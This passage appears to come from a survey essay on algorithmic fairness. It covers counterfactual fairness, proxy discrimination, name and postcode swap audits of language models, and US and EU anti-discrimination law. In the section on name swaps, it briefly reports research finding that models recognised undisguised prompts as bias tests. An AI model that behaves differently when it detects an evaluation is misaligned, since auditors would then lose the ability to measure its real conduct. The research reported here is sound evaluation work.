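P(Ŷ_A←a(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_A←a′(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

The subscript A←a′ means that the auditor sets the attribute to a′ and recalculates everything that depends on it. Both sides of the equation start from the same person's real features.

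Suppose a lender in the invented city gives each neighbourhood a score N and uses it to calculate applicants' credit scores. Let A be 1 for members of group A and 0 for members of group B:

N = 10 − 5A + U

credit score = 50 + 2N

An applicant from group A lives in a neighbourhood with a score of 7, so her credit score is 64. The auditor tests it in three steps:

1. Infer her background factors. Since 7 = 10 − 5 + U, her U is 2.
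2. Change her attribute from A = 1 to A = 0.
3. Recalculate the rest. Her neighbourhood score becomes 10 + 2 = 12 and her credit score 74.

The credit score is not counterfactually fair, because she would have had ten more points as a member of B.

A simpler test, the attribute flip, changes only A. With N still at 7, the credit score stays at 64 and the auditor finds no difference. Every model that ignores the protected attribute passes this test, however much it relies on proxies. The two tests are easy to confuse. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022), a survey of the field, describes counterfactual fairness as requiring the same outcome if the attribute had been different and "all other attributes been equal". But Kusner and colleagues hold constant only what the attribute does not affect.

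Comparing the applicant with her neighbours does not solve the problem either. A member of B in a neighbourhood with a score of 7 has a U of −3, which means he has done worse than is typical for his group. The applicant has done better than is typical for hers, but a test of conditional statistical parity with neighbourhood as the legitimate factor treats them as equivalent.

### The result depends on the graph

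The ten-point difference exists only if group membership affects where people live. Suppose the protected attribute is religion. The town where people grew up affects both their religion and their current neighbourhood, but religion itself doesn't affect where they live. Members of A might still live in neighbourhoods that score five points lower on average, so the lender's data could look the same as before. But changing the applicant's religion would not change her neighbourhood. Her credit score would be 64 either way, and the lender would pass the test.

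Weerts and colleagues draw two causal structures. In both, the neighbourhood helps to predict the protected attribute, but the attribute affects the neighbourhood only in the first. An auditor cannot determine which structure is right from any measure of association. For race in American cities, the history of redlining is strong evidence for the first.

An auditor could also object that people have no more control over where they grew up than over their race, and treat the home town as protected too. The lender would then fail the test again. Kusner and colleagues say that the causes of a protected attribute should typically be protected as well, and give a mother's race as an example. Silva, who co-wrote the original paper, clarifies in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) that this was never a requirement. In his view, people have to make a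 value judgement about which attributes to protect before they apply the definition.

### A fair score needs the protected attribute

One way to make the credit score fair is to base it on U, which group membership does not affect. For example, the lender could use 70 + 2U. But it cannot observe U directly. It has to calculate U from the neighbourhood score and the applicant's group, which gives:

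70 + 2U = 50 + 2N + 10A

So the fair score adds ten points for members of A. The table shows how the two scores perform for the same applicant.

| Formula | Actual score | Group changed, neighbourhood fixed | Group changed, neighbourhood recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 + 2N | 64 | 64 | 74 |
| 50 + 2N + 10A | 74 | 64 | 74 |

The attribute flip gets both cases wrong, because it passes the formula that disadvantages the applicant and fails the one that corrects for that disadvantage.

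An ordinary regression can sometimes correct for a proxy if it includes the protected attribute. Kusner and colleagues imagine that aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents, and that members of one race also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that sets prices by car colour alone overcharges members of that race. If the insurer adds race to a linear regression, the model learns to subtract the part of the preference for red cars that is unrelated to driving.

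Including both the protected attribute and its proxy in a regression does not make the predictions counterfactually fair if the proxy itself affects the outcome. "Counterfactual Fairness" (Kusner et al., 2017) gives the example of a city that predicts arrests from residents' neighbourhoods and race. Segregated housing affects where people live, and police make more arrests where they patrol more, so race still affects the regression's predictions through neighbourhood. To avoid this, the city would have to estimate the background factors that influence both where people live and whether they are arrested, then base its predictions only on those.

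In a test on data about 21,790 American law students, two fair models predicted first-year grades from entrance exam scores and earlier grades. Their prediction errors were 0.929 and 0.918, about 5% to 6% higher than the 0.873 of a model that used all the data. A model without race and sex had an error of 0.894. The two fair models are fair only if their assumptions about how race and sex affect grades are correct.

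In lending, even a perfect forecast of who will default is counterfactually unfair if some members of a protected group default because employers discriminated against them. Silva accepts that lenders using a counterfactually fair score may then lend to people who are likely to struggle with the debt. He suggests that lenders could still use an ordinary forecast to screen out extreme cases, and that governments or charities could bear part of the risk. That is reasonable for a society that wants to share the burden of discrimination, but an individual lender cannot arrange the risk-sharing alone.

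### Is the neighbourhood a proxy or a legitimate reason?

People may accept some of the ways in which group membership affects a decision. In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) distinguish two kinds of feature that a protected attribute affects. A resolving variable is one whose influence people accept as non-discriminatory, such as the department a university applicant chooses. A proxy is one that people think should not influence the decision. An auditor cannot find these labels in the data because they express a judgement about the feature.

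If group membership affects the credit score only through the neighbourhood, calling the neighbourhood a resolving variable clears the lender, while calling it a proxy does not. Kilbertus and colleagues describe two viewpoints that differ on features with neither label. In the sceptical viewpoint, every route from group membership to the decision is suspect unless a resolving variable blocks it. In the benevolent viewpoint, every route is acceptable unless it passes through a proxy. The choice of viewpoint therefore determines whether the lender has to defend using an unlabelled feature or a critic has to object to it.

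Path-specific fairness lets an auditor accept some routes and reject others. Kusner and colleagues do this by keeping the features on acceptable routes at their real values and recalculating the rest. Suppose the lender also counts the number of years E that applicants have spent in their current job:

credit score = 50 + 2N + 3E

The applicant has N = 7 and E = 4, so she scores 76. As a member of B she would have had N = 12 and E = 6.

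| Routes the auditor accepts | Her score as a member of B | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92 | 16 |
| Job | 86 | 10 |
| Neighbourhood | 82 | 6 |
| Both | 76 | 0 |

An auditor who accepts only the job route therefore attributes ten points to discrimination through the neighbourhood.

Suppose a lender has removed the neighbourhood from its model but gives two credit points per €1,000 of savings, and every extra neighbourhood point increases people's savings by €1,000, perhaps because insurance is cheaper in better areas. Kilbertus and colleagues show how to cancel the neighbourhood's remaining influence, which in the example means using:

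2 × (savings in thousands − N)

To do this, the lender needs the neighbourhood score and needs to know how much the neighbourhood itself affects savings. The correlation between neighbourhood and savings can be misleading. If discrimination at work also lowers the savings of members of A, part of the correlation reflects their jobs instead of their neighbourhoods.

Kilbertus and colleagues also prove that an auditor cannot always tell from data alone whether a protected attribute affects a prediction only through resolving features, even after people have agreed on which features are resolving. They construct two causal models that produce identical data. In one, the protected attribute affects the prediction only through a resolving feature, while in the other it also has an influence that bypasses that feature. An auditor could sometimes tell such models apart by assuming that no effects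 cancel out exactly, but a designer who corrects for a proxy creates this kind of cancellation.

*Decomposing Discrimination* (2026) applies this kind of analysis to mortgages in New York State in 2022. Lenders rejected 17.0% of 6,744 Black applicants and 9.5% of 82,721 white ones. The routes it considers include income, debt and the minority share of the applicant's neighbourhood, which averaged 57.7% for Black applicants and 27.2% for white ones. An auditor who accepted the neighbourhood route as legitimate would exclude any effect of redlining from the measured discrimination. The paper also treats the whole 7.5 percentage point difference in rejection rates as an effect of race, which is correct only if no factor affects both an applicant's race and the lender's decision.

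### What if the causal model is wrong?

*Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (Kilbertus, 2021) examines unmeasured confounding, in which a factor missing from the data explains part of an apparent effect. Suppose group membership lowers the neighbourhood score by only three points, and some shared cause accounts for the other two. As a member of B, the applicant would then live in a neighbourhood with a score of 10. The supposedly fair formula, 50 + 2N + 10A, gives her 74 points in reality but would give her only 70 as a member of B. The formula adds ten points for members of A when six would have been fair, so it favours them by four points.

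Kilbertus developed tools that calculate how unfair a model could become for a given amount of hidden confounding, and tested them on the law school data and a survey of staff in Britain's National Health Service. The tools let an auditor report how wrong the assumptions would have to be to change the result, but someone still has to judge how much confounding is plausible.

The equation for N also gives the applicant the same U in both groups, an assumption that is harder to check. It implies that if she did two points better than expected as a member of A, she would also have done so as a member of B. Those two points may have been luck, such as finding a cheap flat. If her luck as a member of B would have been unrelated to her luck as a member of A, her expected neighbourhood score would be 10 and her expected credit score 70, not 74. Silva points out that no experiment can distinguish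 between such models, because nobody can observe the same person in both groups. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge this and advise treating the untestable parts of a causal model as provisional conjectures.

An auditor can at least try several models. The applicant loses six points under one assumption about luck and ten under the other, so the lender fails the test under both. If the neighbourhood has no causal connection to the attribute, however, the difference is zero.

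### Can race change while the person stays the same?

The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann and the philosopher Lily Hu object to the counterfactual itself, arguing that race cannot be separated from the disadvantages it is said to cause. In a segregated society, for example, being confined to certain neighbourhoods may be part of what it means to belong to a racial group. If so, "the same applicant with a different race" does not describe a definite person, and a causal diagram with an arrow from race to neighbourhood misrepresents how the two are related.

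*The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) argues that anyone who uses the definition must first choose which alternative worlds to consider and decide what makes one of them close to the real world. Suppose the lender had mistaken the applicant for a member of B on the day she applied. Her neighbourhood score would still be 7 and her credit score 64. If she had instead been born to parents from group B, she might have grown up elsewhere and had a credit score of 74. Both scenarios change her race, but only the second reveals a disadvantage.

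Kusner and colleagues reply that an imagined change of race can be shorthand for many more specific changes, each of which may be possible on its own. They think it is counterproductive to deny that race can be a cause, because people can call a disadvantage unfair only if they can trace it to race. Silva also rejects the objection, arguing that the complexity of race does not prevent researchers from studying the effects of particular aspects of it. Kilbertus and colleagues avoid the problem by imagining changes to proxies, such as a name or a language spoken at home.

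These replies work well when the auditor can say which aspect of race is at issue, such as an employer's reaction to a name on a résumé. They are less convincing for the effect of race on where someone lives, which may reflect several generations of discrimination. An auditor who wants to include that effect should state exactly what the person's alternative life would have been, not just that their race would have been different.

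### Is it just statistical parity?

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argue in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that the causal model adds little. They prove that a counterfactually fair prediction also satisfies statistical parity if the background factors are independent of the protected attribute. In the neighbourhood example, 70 + 2U has the same distribution in both groups if U does. An auditor who accepts that assumption can therefore use a parity test to find violations without calculating counterfactuals.

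The assumption does not always hold. In the example where people's home towns affect both their religion and neighbourhood, the formula 50 + 2N is counterfactually fair, but members of A still score ten points lower on average. Silva accepts the proof for the basic definition but adds that path-specific versions have no simple connection to statistical parity.

The reverse claim, that any prediction satisfying parity is counterfactually fair, is more controversial. Rosenblatt and Witter take such a prediction and treat it as the background factor. They assume the protected attribute does not affect background factors, so changing the attribute cannot change the prediction. Silva objects that this turns a mathematical construction into a claim about real causes. Suppose a lender ranks applicants by neighbourhood within each group and approves the top half, so that both groups have an approval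 rate of 50%. If every applicant in the top half of one group would have been in the bottom half of the other, and vice versa, changing an applicant's group would always reverse the decision.

If luck stays the same, the top half of one group would also have been in the top half of the other, and the lender passes both tests. The dispute is therefore about who chooses the causal model. Rosenblatt and Witter consider a setting in which they can build one to suit the prediction, and they cite earlier work showing that parity is not enough when the model is already fixed. An auditor wants to know how a lender's decisions affect real people, so the auditor needs a causal model that describes the city and cannot adjust it to make the lender pass.

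### Changing names in prompts

Researchers have recently run many attribute-flip tests on language models. They submit the same request several times, changing only a name, a postcode or some other cue, and compare the answers.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They used 12 fictional profiles each for hiring, lending and emergency medicine, and tested every profile under 40 names that signalled race and gender. The models rated applicants, accepted or rejected them, or ranked them in groups of four. None of the 36 planned comparisons between white applicants and other groups showed a significant difference after correction for multiple testing. In hiring, the models shortlisted 56% of applicants, and the gap between Black and white names was 0.2 percentage points.

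*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) summarises several other audits that found bias, including one with 750,000 prompts in which hiring and salary recommendations favoured white female-sounding names. The studies used different models, names and questions, so the newer result does not necessarily mean the bias has gone away.

Models can also recognise a test. When Vohra and Ravikiran gave models four applications that differed only in name, the models ranked all four equally every time. When asked what the request was for, they described it as a test for bias 89% of the time. But they also tied every set of applications that differed only in a hobby or the neighbourhood, so the ties may have occurred because the applications were otherwise identical. The researchers then hid the comparison by mixing in applications of varying quality. The models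 identified this version as a bias test only 2% of the time, and there was still no detectable racial difference. Being listed first improved a candidate's position by 0.11 places, an effect at least as large as that of any group of names.

The choice of cue can matter more than the group it signals. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) used 14.8 million prompts to test how three models answered questions about health, salaries and the law. They signalled that a user was Black or white through a name, a dialect, an earlier conversation or an explicit statement, and measured how each cue changed the answers compared with a prompt without one. The changes for Black and white users had a correlation of 0.98 when the cue was the same, but the changes from different cues for the same group had a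 correlation of only 0.66. For legal advice from GPT-5.2, some cues suggested a bias in favour of Black users and others a bias against them.

Proxies complicate a test of counterfactual fairness partly because the cues carry other information. Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge that names also suggest social class, which their design cannot separate from race. Swapping names also leaves a person's writing style unchanged. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) found that models respond to signs of identity in how users write, and recommend lower salaries to non-white job applicants.

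### Changing postcodes in prompts

Swapping postcodes tests how a model responds to the proxy itself. In *Socioeconomic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, Wong (2026) described a patient with a persistent headache, blurred vision and nausea, and asked three models whether the patient should go to the emergency room. Some prompts stated the patient's insurance, job or housing. Others gave only a US ZIP code from one of six pairs, each with a rich and a poor area. In the New York pair, median household income was $158,677 in one area and $24,086 in the other.

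The table shows the range of referral rates across the stated circumstances, then how much more often each model referred patients from the poorer ZIP codes.

| Model | Range with stated circumstances | Difference by ZIP code | Pairs with more referrals from the poorer area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50 points | 11.4 points | 6 of 6 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 13 points | 2.0 points | 2 of 6 |
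| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37 points | −0.1 points | 0 of 6 |

Gemini referred 75.1% of patients from poor areas and 63.7% of those from rich ones. None of its 2,100 responses to prompts with a ZIP code mentioned income, cost or location, so an auditor who read only its explanations would have missed the gap. Telling Gemini to ignore where patients live reduced the gap to 5.8 points.

The results for the other two models are less reassuring than they look. Differences this small, with the p-values Wong reports (0.03 and 0.31), imply that each model gave the same recommendation almost every time. If both already recommended the emergency room for nearly everyone, a modest effect of ZIP code would be hard to detect.

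It is also unclear whom Gemini's behaviour harms. Wong suggests that the model's answers may reflect an assumption that poorer patients cannot easily see a doctor later, although this assumption never appears in them. An unnecessary emergency visit can be expensive, but these symptoms need urgent attention whatever the patient's income. On that view, the behaviour harms the richer patients, whom the model referred too rarely. Wong tested only one set of symptoms and did not control for the racial make-up of the ZIP codes, so Gemini may have responded to race as well as income.

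Other audits show that the direction of bias depends on the task. *'Rich Dad, Poor Lad'* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2025) used five million prompts about fictional college applicants and found that four open models favoured those of low socioeconomic status, even among applicants with similar academic results. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) found that language models adapted for making decisions gave lower ratings to regions with poorer socioeconomic conditions on all five subjective topics, including intelligence and morality.

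A place name can also have an effect beyond the location it identifies. To isolate this effect, *Is Your Neighborhood Safe?* (2026) asked seven models how safe it is to walk at night in neighbourhoods of Chicago and Los Angeles, giving the name, the coordinates or both. Coordinates identify the place without naming it, so a difference between the ratings shows the effect of the name. The study also compared the ratings with recorded violent crime, which helps to separate a neighbourhood's reputation from its actual danger.

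### What a swap leaves out

In the neighbourhood example, the difference of ten credit points is the product of two effects. Belonging to group A lowers the neighbourhood score by five points, and each of those points is worth two credit points. A postcode swap can measure the second effect but not the first. A name swap would show no difference, because the lender's formula ignores names.

Many audits remove the link between race and neighbourhood. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) used 1,500 pairs of synthetic mortgage applications with typically Black or white names, and assigned each applicant a county at random from a list of ten. Race is therefore unrelated to location in these applications, unlike in real ones. This works well for isolating a model's reaction to names, but a model that passes could still disadvantage Black applicants by penalising the places where many of them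 live.

The missing effect is easier to study in housing assistants, because the neighbourhood is the model's output. *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment* (2026) varies the race of people looking for a home and records which ZIP codes models recommend. It describes an earlier audit in which GPT-4 steered people to different areas by race, and its default recommendations were closest to those for white people. If such a tool steered members of A to neighbourhoods with low scores, and a lender then used those scores, a name-swap test of the lender's model would still find no difference.

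In *PopResume*, Yu, Park and Moon (2026) tried to include both effects in one audit of hiring. They generated 60,800 résumés for five occupations, using US population data to keep the relationships between race, gender, education, experience, names and addresses realistic. They then divided the effect of race or gender on a model's score into a part that runs through education and experience, which they treated as legitimate, and a "redlining" part that runs through name and address. Because each route can change the effect of the other, they calculated the effects in both orders and averaged them.

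In eight models, they found five patterns of discrimination that overall differences between groups did not reveal. This can happen when the two routes have opposite effects and cancel out. However, their analysis uses only the state from each address. North and South in the invented city would be recorded as the same state, so the audit could not detect a model that favoured one over the other.

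## When does using a revealing feature count as discrimination?

Two auditors can agree on every number and still disagree about whether a lender has discriminated. In the invented city, they might agree that the correlation between district and group membership is 0.53, that the lender's model relies on district, and that the approval rate is 20 percentage points lower for group A than for group B. Whether this is discrimination depends on what they think makes a feature a proxy and on which law applies to the lender.

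### Is a strong correlation enough?

*The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, an article in the *California Law Review*, says that people commonly call a feature a proxy for race simply because it correlates strongly with race. An auditor needs only a table of features and groups to apply this definition, and district would count as a proxy at any threshold up to 0.53.

The correlation between district and race is the same whatever a company uses the district for. One insurer might charge people in a district more because the river floods there, while another does so because it is in effect guessing their race. A courier needs the district to deliver parcels. A rule against using any feature that correlates strongly with race would prohibit all three uses, which is far more than most people want, and would also cover income and education wherever they correlate strongly with race. Raising the threshold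 for a strong correlation would not separate the three cases, because whether the rule applied to them would depend only on how segregated the city is.

### Does the feature work because it tracks the group?

Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, define proxy discrimination by why a feature is useful to the company. A neutral practice that disproportionately harms a protected group is proxy discrimination if its usefulness comes "at least in part" from that disproportionate effect. Redlining is the classic intentional case. A model can also do this without anyone knowing, if group membership helps predict an outcome and the model lacks more direct data on the reason.

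Prince and Schwarcz's main example is a life insurer whose model charges more to members of a Facebook group. The group campaigns for African Americans to have better access to tests for BRCA genetic variants, which are linked to certain cancers. Its members are relatively likely to have a family history of these cancers. If the insurer controlled for genetic risk, membership would probably stop predicting claims, so membership is a proxy for genetic information. Many members are also Black, but controlling for race would leave membership just as predictive. Prince and Schwarcz therefore do not regard it as a proxy for race, assuming that factors such as income and access to healthcare explain any racial difference in life expectancy.

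An auditor can apply the same check to a postcode. The table lists three insurers in the invented city that set prices by district.

| What affects claims | Price difference between North and South | Difference after controlling for group | Proxy discrimination? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group only | €56 | €0 | Yes |
| Group, and flooding in North | €96 | €40 | Yes, in part |
| Location only | €100 | €100 | No |

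Hellman (2025), in *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, objects that this approach misses an important kind of redlining. She imagines a bank whose algorithm has no data on race but uses ZIP codes to predict repayment, and disproportionately excludes Black and Latino borrowers. ZIP codes would still predict repayment after controlling for race, because they also correlate with wealth and income.

Hellman takes Prince and Schwarcz to mean that a proxy's predictive power must come *only* from its correlation with the protected attribute. Prince and Schwarcz wrote "at least in part", so the bank could still meet their definition if race accounted for some of the ZIP code's predictive power.

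Her objection is stronger when race accounts for none of the district's predictive power. Suppose 60% of group A and 10% of group B live in North, the poorer district. In both groups, 20% of people in North and 60% of people in South have savings. Of those with savings, 5% default on a loan, compared with 15% of those without. The default rate is then 13% in North and 9% in South. Controlling for group doesn't change this difference, so using the district is not proxy discrimination under Prince and Schwarcz's definition. But a model that uses district predicts an average default rate of 11.4% for A and 9.4% for B. If past discrimination explains why so many members of A live in North, the definition excludes a case that many people would want it to cover.

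Other definitions are based on that history. In earlier work, Hellman considered and then criticised the idea that a feature is a proxy if it correlates with a protected attribute because of past discrimination or injustice. The philosopher Gabrielle Johnson holds a similar view, but does not require any correlation today. These definitions plausibly cover ZIP codes in American cities, but Hellman points out that they probably don't cover the Facebook group, since people with a genetic risk might seek each other out even in a society that had never mistreated them. They would also be hard to apply where immigrants live close together partly because of discrimination by landlords and partly to be near relatives.

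### Must an auditor show both capacity and use?

Weerts and colleagues combine proxy capacity and proxy use to define a form of direct discrimination in EU law. Direct discrimination does not require intent, and a company generally cannot justify it. In *Dekker*, a 1990 case, the EU's Court of Justice held that an employer who refuses to hire a woman because she is pregnant discriminates directly by sex, since pregnancy is inextricably linked to sex. Weerts and colleagues propose two conditions for an algorithm:

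1. It contains a criterion, or a combination of criteria, that is inextricably linked to a protected characteristic.
2. It applies that criterion in a way that treats someone less favourably.

The courier would pass this test because it does not treat anyone less favourably. The lender would probably pass too, because both groups live in both districts, so the link between district and group is much looser than the link between pregnancy and sex. A model that rejected everyone in a hostel where all the residents belonged to A would be closer to *Dekker*.

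A looser standard would cover more postcodes, but it would also make the flood insurer's prices unlawful, because the insurer could not defend them by citing the floods. The strict standard seldom covers postcodes and leaves most of them to the law on indirect discrimination, which allows a justification.

The framework is harder to defend against the objection that nobody knows exactly what "inextricably linked" means. Weerts and colleagues acknowledge that the Court has decided this intuitively and sometimes inconsistently. They also accept that a model can discriminate directly without meeting their conditions, so their test can identify suspicious models but can't show that a model is free of direct discrimination. In human decisions, for example, it is enough that a protected characteristic influenced the decision-maker, even subconsciously.

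### Is "proxy" a moral conclusion?

In Hellman's view, calling a neutral feature a proxy means saying that people should treat it as if it were the protected attribute. The label is then the conclusion of a moral argument, so it cannot be evidence for that argument. Reaching the conclusion first requires a view of what discrimination is and why the law protects characteristics such as race and sex.

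Suppose the lender rejects people in North only because more of them default. Someone who thinks the law protects race to prevent past injustice from causing further harm has good reason to treat the district as a proxy. Someone who agrees with them on every statistic, but thinks discrimination consists of acting on prejudice, would find nothing wrong with the lender's motives.

US constitutional law focuses on intent. Hellman cites *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney*, a 1979 case about a Massachusetts law that gave veterans a lifetime preference for civil service jobs. At the time, 97.7% of veterans were men, but the Supreme Court upheld the preference because the state had not adopted it to disadvantage women. Being a veteran did not legally count as a proxy for sex, even though it revealed a person's sex almost with certainty.

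Hellman's account gives lenders little practical help. A lender needs to know whether it may use postcodes before it builds a model, and cannot wait for people to agree on why race deserves protection. But a numerical threshold would not remove that disagreement, because whoever set the threshold would have to take a side.

### Who should decide?

*The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* argues that no technical property makes a variable a proxy for race, so any definition is a political choice. It notes that American courts have described location and ancestry as proxies for race, but have declined to recognise others that correlate highly with it, such as pending criminal charges and certain hairstyles. Programmers now make similar choices when they select a model's inputs, with little legal guidance and often by relying on their intuitions about race.

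The article also questions whether anyone can separate race from its proxies. In the 1920s, American judges had to decide whether Bhagat Singh Thind, an immigrant from India, was white and could therefore become a citizen. The appeals court's question to the Supreme Court mentioned his caste, religion, ancestry and birthplace, and the judges were using such features to decide his race. If such features help to define race, a statistical method cannot simply remove the influence of race and leave the rest intact. This challenges methods such as the discrimination-free insurance price, which treats group membership as a separate variable. Methods that examine a model's results instead do not avoid the problem, because someone still has to decide how large a difference between groups is acceptable.

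Choosing a definition of discrimination is political, but applying one can still be technical. Suppose a legislature decided that insurers may charge more for flood risk but not for a guess about which group a customer belongs to. An auditor with reliable group data could then calculate that €40 of the €96 price difference is lawful and €56 is not. Such a public decision would also address the concern, raised in the article, that technology companies now make these choices themselves.

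### The US credit rule of 2026

For almost 50 years, the regulation that implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act included an "effects test". Under this test, a lender could break the law without intending to discriminate if one of its practices disproportionately harmed a protected group. The lender could defend the practice by showing that it met a legitimate business need that no less harmful practice could meet equally well.

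The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which is responsible for the regulation, removed the test in a rule published on 22 April 2026, and the change took effect on 21 July. Under the new rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a neutral criterion is unlawful only if it serves as a proxy for a protected characteristic and the lender chose or used it "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people because of that characteristic.

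The lender that approves 40% of applicants in North and 80% in South breaks the rule if it chose this policy to keep out members of A, but not if it only wanted to avoid defaults. In the second case, it complies even if another policy would have avoided as many defaults with a smaller gap between the groups.

The rule also covers a lender that intends to help a group. Hellman quotes a July 2025 memorandum by Attorney General Pam Bondi that uses almost the same wording for universities and other recipients of federal money. The memorandum lists "geographic targeting" among the criteria that can serve as unlawful proxies. A lender that relaxed its standards in North to approve more members of A might therefore face more legal risk than one that rejected most people there to increase its profits.

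The CFPB based the change mainly on the statute's wording. In *Inclusive Communities*, a 2015 case about the Fair Housing Act, the Supreme Court held that anti-discrimination laws cover unintended effects if their text refers to the consequences of actions and this reading fits their purpose. The Fair Housing Act forbids people to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race, whereas the credit statute only forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race and other characteristics, wording that in the CFPB's view does not refer to consequences. The agency that created the effects test had relied on congressional reports rather than on the statute itself.

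The CFPB also cited concerns that the effects test discourages innovation, including the use of AI to expand access to credit, and encourages lenders to consider race when they design their policies, which might violate the Constitution. President Trump had also ordered federal agencies in April 2025 to eliminate liability for disparate impact as far as possible.

Most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal opposed it. The National Consumer Law Center replies in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that the Supreme Court used the words "on the basis of" in *Griggs*, the high-school diploma case that established disparate-impact liability in employment. A 1976 Senate report said that courts and agencies could consider the effects of lenders' practices, and cited *Griggs* as a guide. Some commenters added that the statute makes intent a factor in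 setting punitive damages, which would make little sense if every violation were intentional. The CFPB answers that there are degrees of intent.

The critics' best argument comes from the Fair Housing Act. Its section on mortgages and other property transactions forbids discrimination "because of" race and, like the credit statute, does not mention effects. The Supreme Court still held in 2015 that the section covers disparate impact.

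The CFPB replies that the same section exempts property appraisers who consider a neighbourhood's schools or other factors that are not protected characteristics. It argues that Congress would not have needed this exemption if the section covered only intentional discrimination. But the CFPB concedes that Congress added the exemption long after it passed the section. Relying on a later amendment fits poorly with the agency's argument about the credit statute, where it gives little weight to what later Congresses may have thought the law meant.

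The courts have not settled whether the credit statute allows liability for disparate impact. The CFPB counts two federal appeals courts that found it does and two that assumed so without deciding. The Supreme Court has never ruled on the question.

Two lawsuits now challenge the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations filed the first in Washington, D.C., on 27 May 2026. According to the legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor, they did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, and both sides will be filing arguments until 12 January 2027. Its forecast is that the case will reach the Supreme Court, where the conservative majority may well side with the CFPB. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development organisations filed the second lawsuit on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of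 Fair Lending Protections*).

The rule also narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying for credit. It used to cover "acts or practices", which made it useful against lenders that avoided opening branches or advertising in Black neighbourhoods. The ban now covers only statements and images. NCLC expects lenders to use targeted online advertising to exclude some groups from their best offers. An audit of a lender's approval model would miss this, because people who never see an offer may never apply.

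### Where effects still matter in US law

The Fair Housing Act still covers disparate impact in mortgages and other loans secured by a home, so a bank that used the same postcode model for mortgages and car loans would face a federal disparate-impact test only for the mortgages.

In January 2026, the housing department proposed to delete its regulation on how to apply the test. According to the law firm Spencer Fane, the department says this would not change the statute or prevent claims that courts recognise. Courts would have to work out the details without the regulation.

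State laws fill some of the gap. On 17 September 2026, the attorneys general of 14 states, including California, New York and Illinois, issued the *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*. It covers housing, lending, employment, education and healthcare, according to *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (Smith, 2026). The attorneys general explain that civil rights laws forbid both intentional discrimination and unjustified disparate impact, and that what counts as a justification depends on the context. For example, the needs of a particular business or profession may justify a hiring practice that affects groups differently.

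The guidance creates no new obligations. Its main practical point is that a company cannot assume a practice is lawful just because federal agencies have stopped objecting to its effects. NCLC adds that state law may now be the main route for disparate impact claims involving credit cards, car loans and personal loans.

Since 1 January 2026, the Illinois Human Rights Act has forbidden employers to use AI that has the effect of discriminating against protected groups in decisions such as hiring, promotion and dismissal. It also explicitly forbids them to use ZIP codes as a proxy for those groups.

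The ban covers the use of a ZIP code only "as a proxy", a phrase the statute does not define. It is therefore unclear whether an employer may use one to estimate an applicant's commuting time. If intent is necessary, the employer could defend itself by showing that it cared only about commuting time. If a strong correlation is enough, almost any use of ZIP codes in a segregated city would be unlawful.

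Prince and Schwarcz consider bans on obvious proxies ineffective, because a model without them will use less obvious ones. An employer subject to Illinois's ZIP code ban could use travel distance or the name of an applicant's school instead. But the state's ban on discriminatory effects would still apply to an AI system that used these features, so the weakness of the ZIP code ban matters less.

### The electricity meters in Dupnitsa

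The leading European case on neighbourhoods, *CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria*, concerned electricity meters, not an algorithm. In 1999 and 2000, the electricity company CHEZ installed the meters in a mostly Roma district of the Bulgarian town of Dupnitsa on pylons, six to seven metres above the ground, compared with about 1.7 metres in other districts. The company said it wanted to prevent tampering and illegal connections.

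Anelia Nikolova ran a shop in the district and could not read her meter. She complained of discrimination, although she was not Roma. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that EU law protected her too, because she suffered the same disadvantage as her Roma neighbours. A company therefore cannot escape the law by pointing out that a neighbourhood is mixed. In the invented city, the 70 members of group B in North could also complain about a lender's policy aimed at group A.

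The Court left the final decision to the Bulgarian court but said the practice would be direct discrimination if the company had introduced or kept it for reasons related to the ethnic origin of most residents. Several facts suggested that it had. The company had said in other proceedings that Roma people were mainly responsible for the tampering, and it had relied on "common knowledge" instead of producing evidence of the damage. It had also treated every household as a suspect, whether or not anyone had tampered with its meter. Once a claimant has established facts that suggest discrimination, the company must prove there was none.

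If the company's reasons had nothing to do with ethnic origin, the practice could still be indirect discrimination, because it put Roma people at a particular disadvantage. The company would then have to justify it in several steps:

1. It must have a legitimate aim. Preventing fraud and keeping the network safe both qualify, but the company had to prove that tampering had occurred in the district and explain why a serious risk remained.
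2. The measure must be suitable for achieving that aim.
3. No less harmful measure may be equally effective. The Bulgarian equality commission had suggested that other companies protected their meters in less restrictive ways.
4. The harm must not be out of proportion to the aim. The Court considered the practice stigmatising and noted that it prevented residents from checking their own electricity use.

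The Court indicated that the harm appeared disproportionate.

An insurer in the invented city could probably justify the €40 it charges people in North for floods. The other €56 would be harder to justify, because the insurer could cover its costs without guessing anyone's group by charging the discrimination-free price, provided it could lawfully obtain the data to calculate that price. In the Netherlands, DUO's risk profile failed a similar test because the agency had no objective justification for its criteria.

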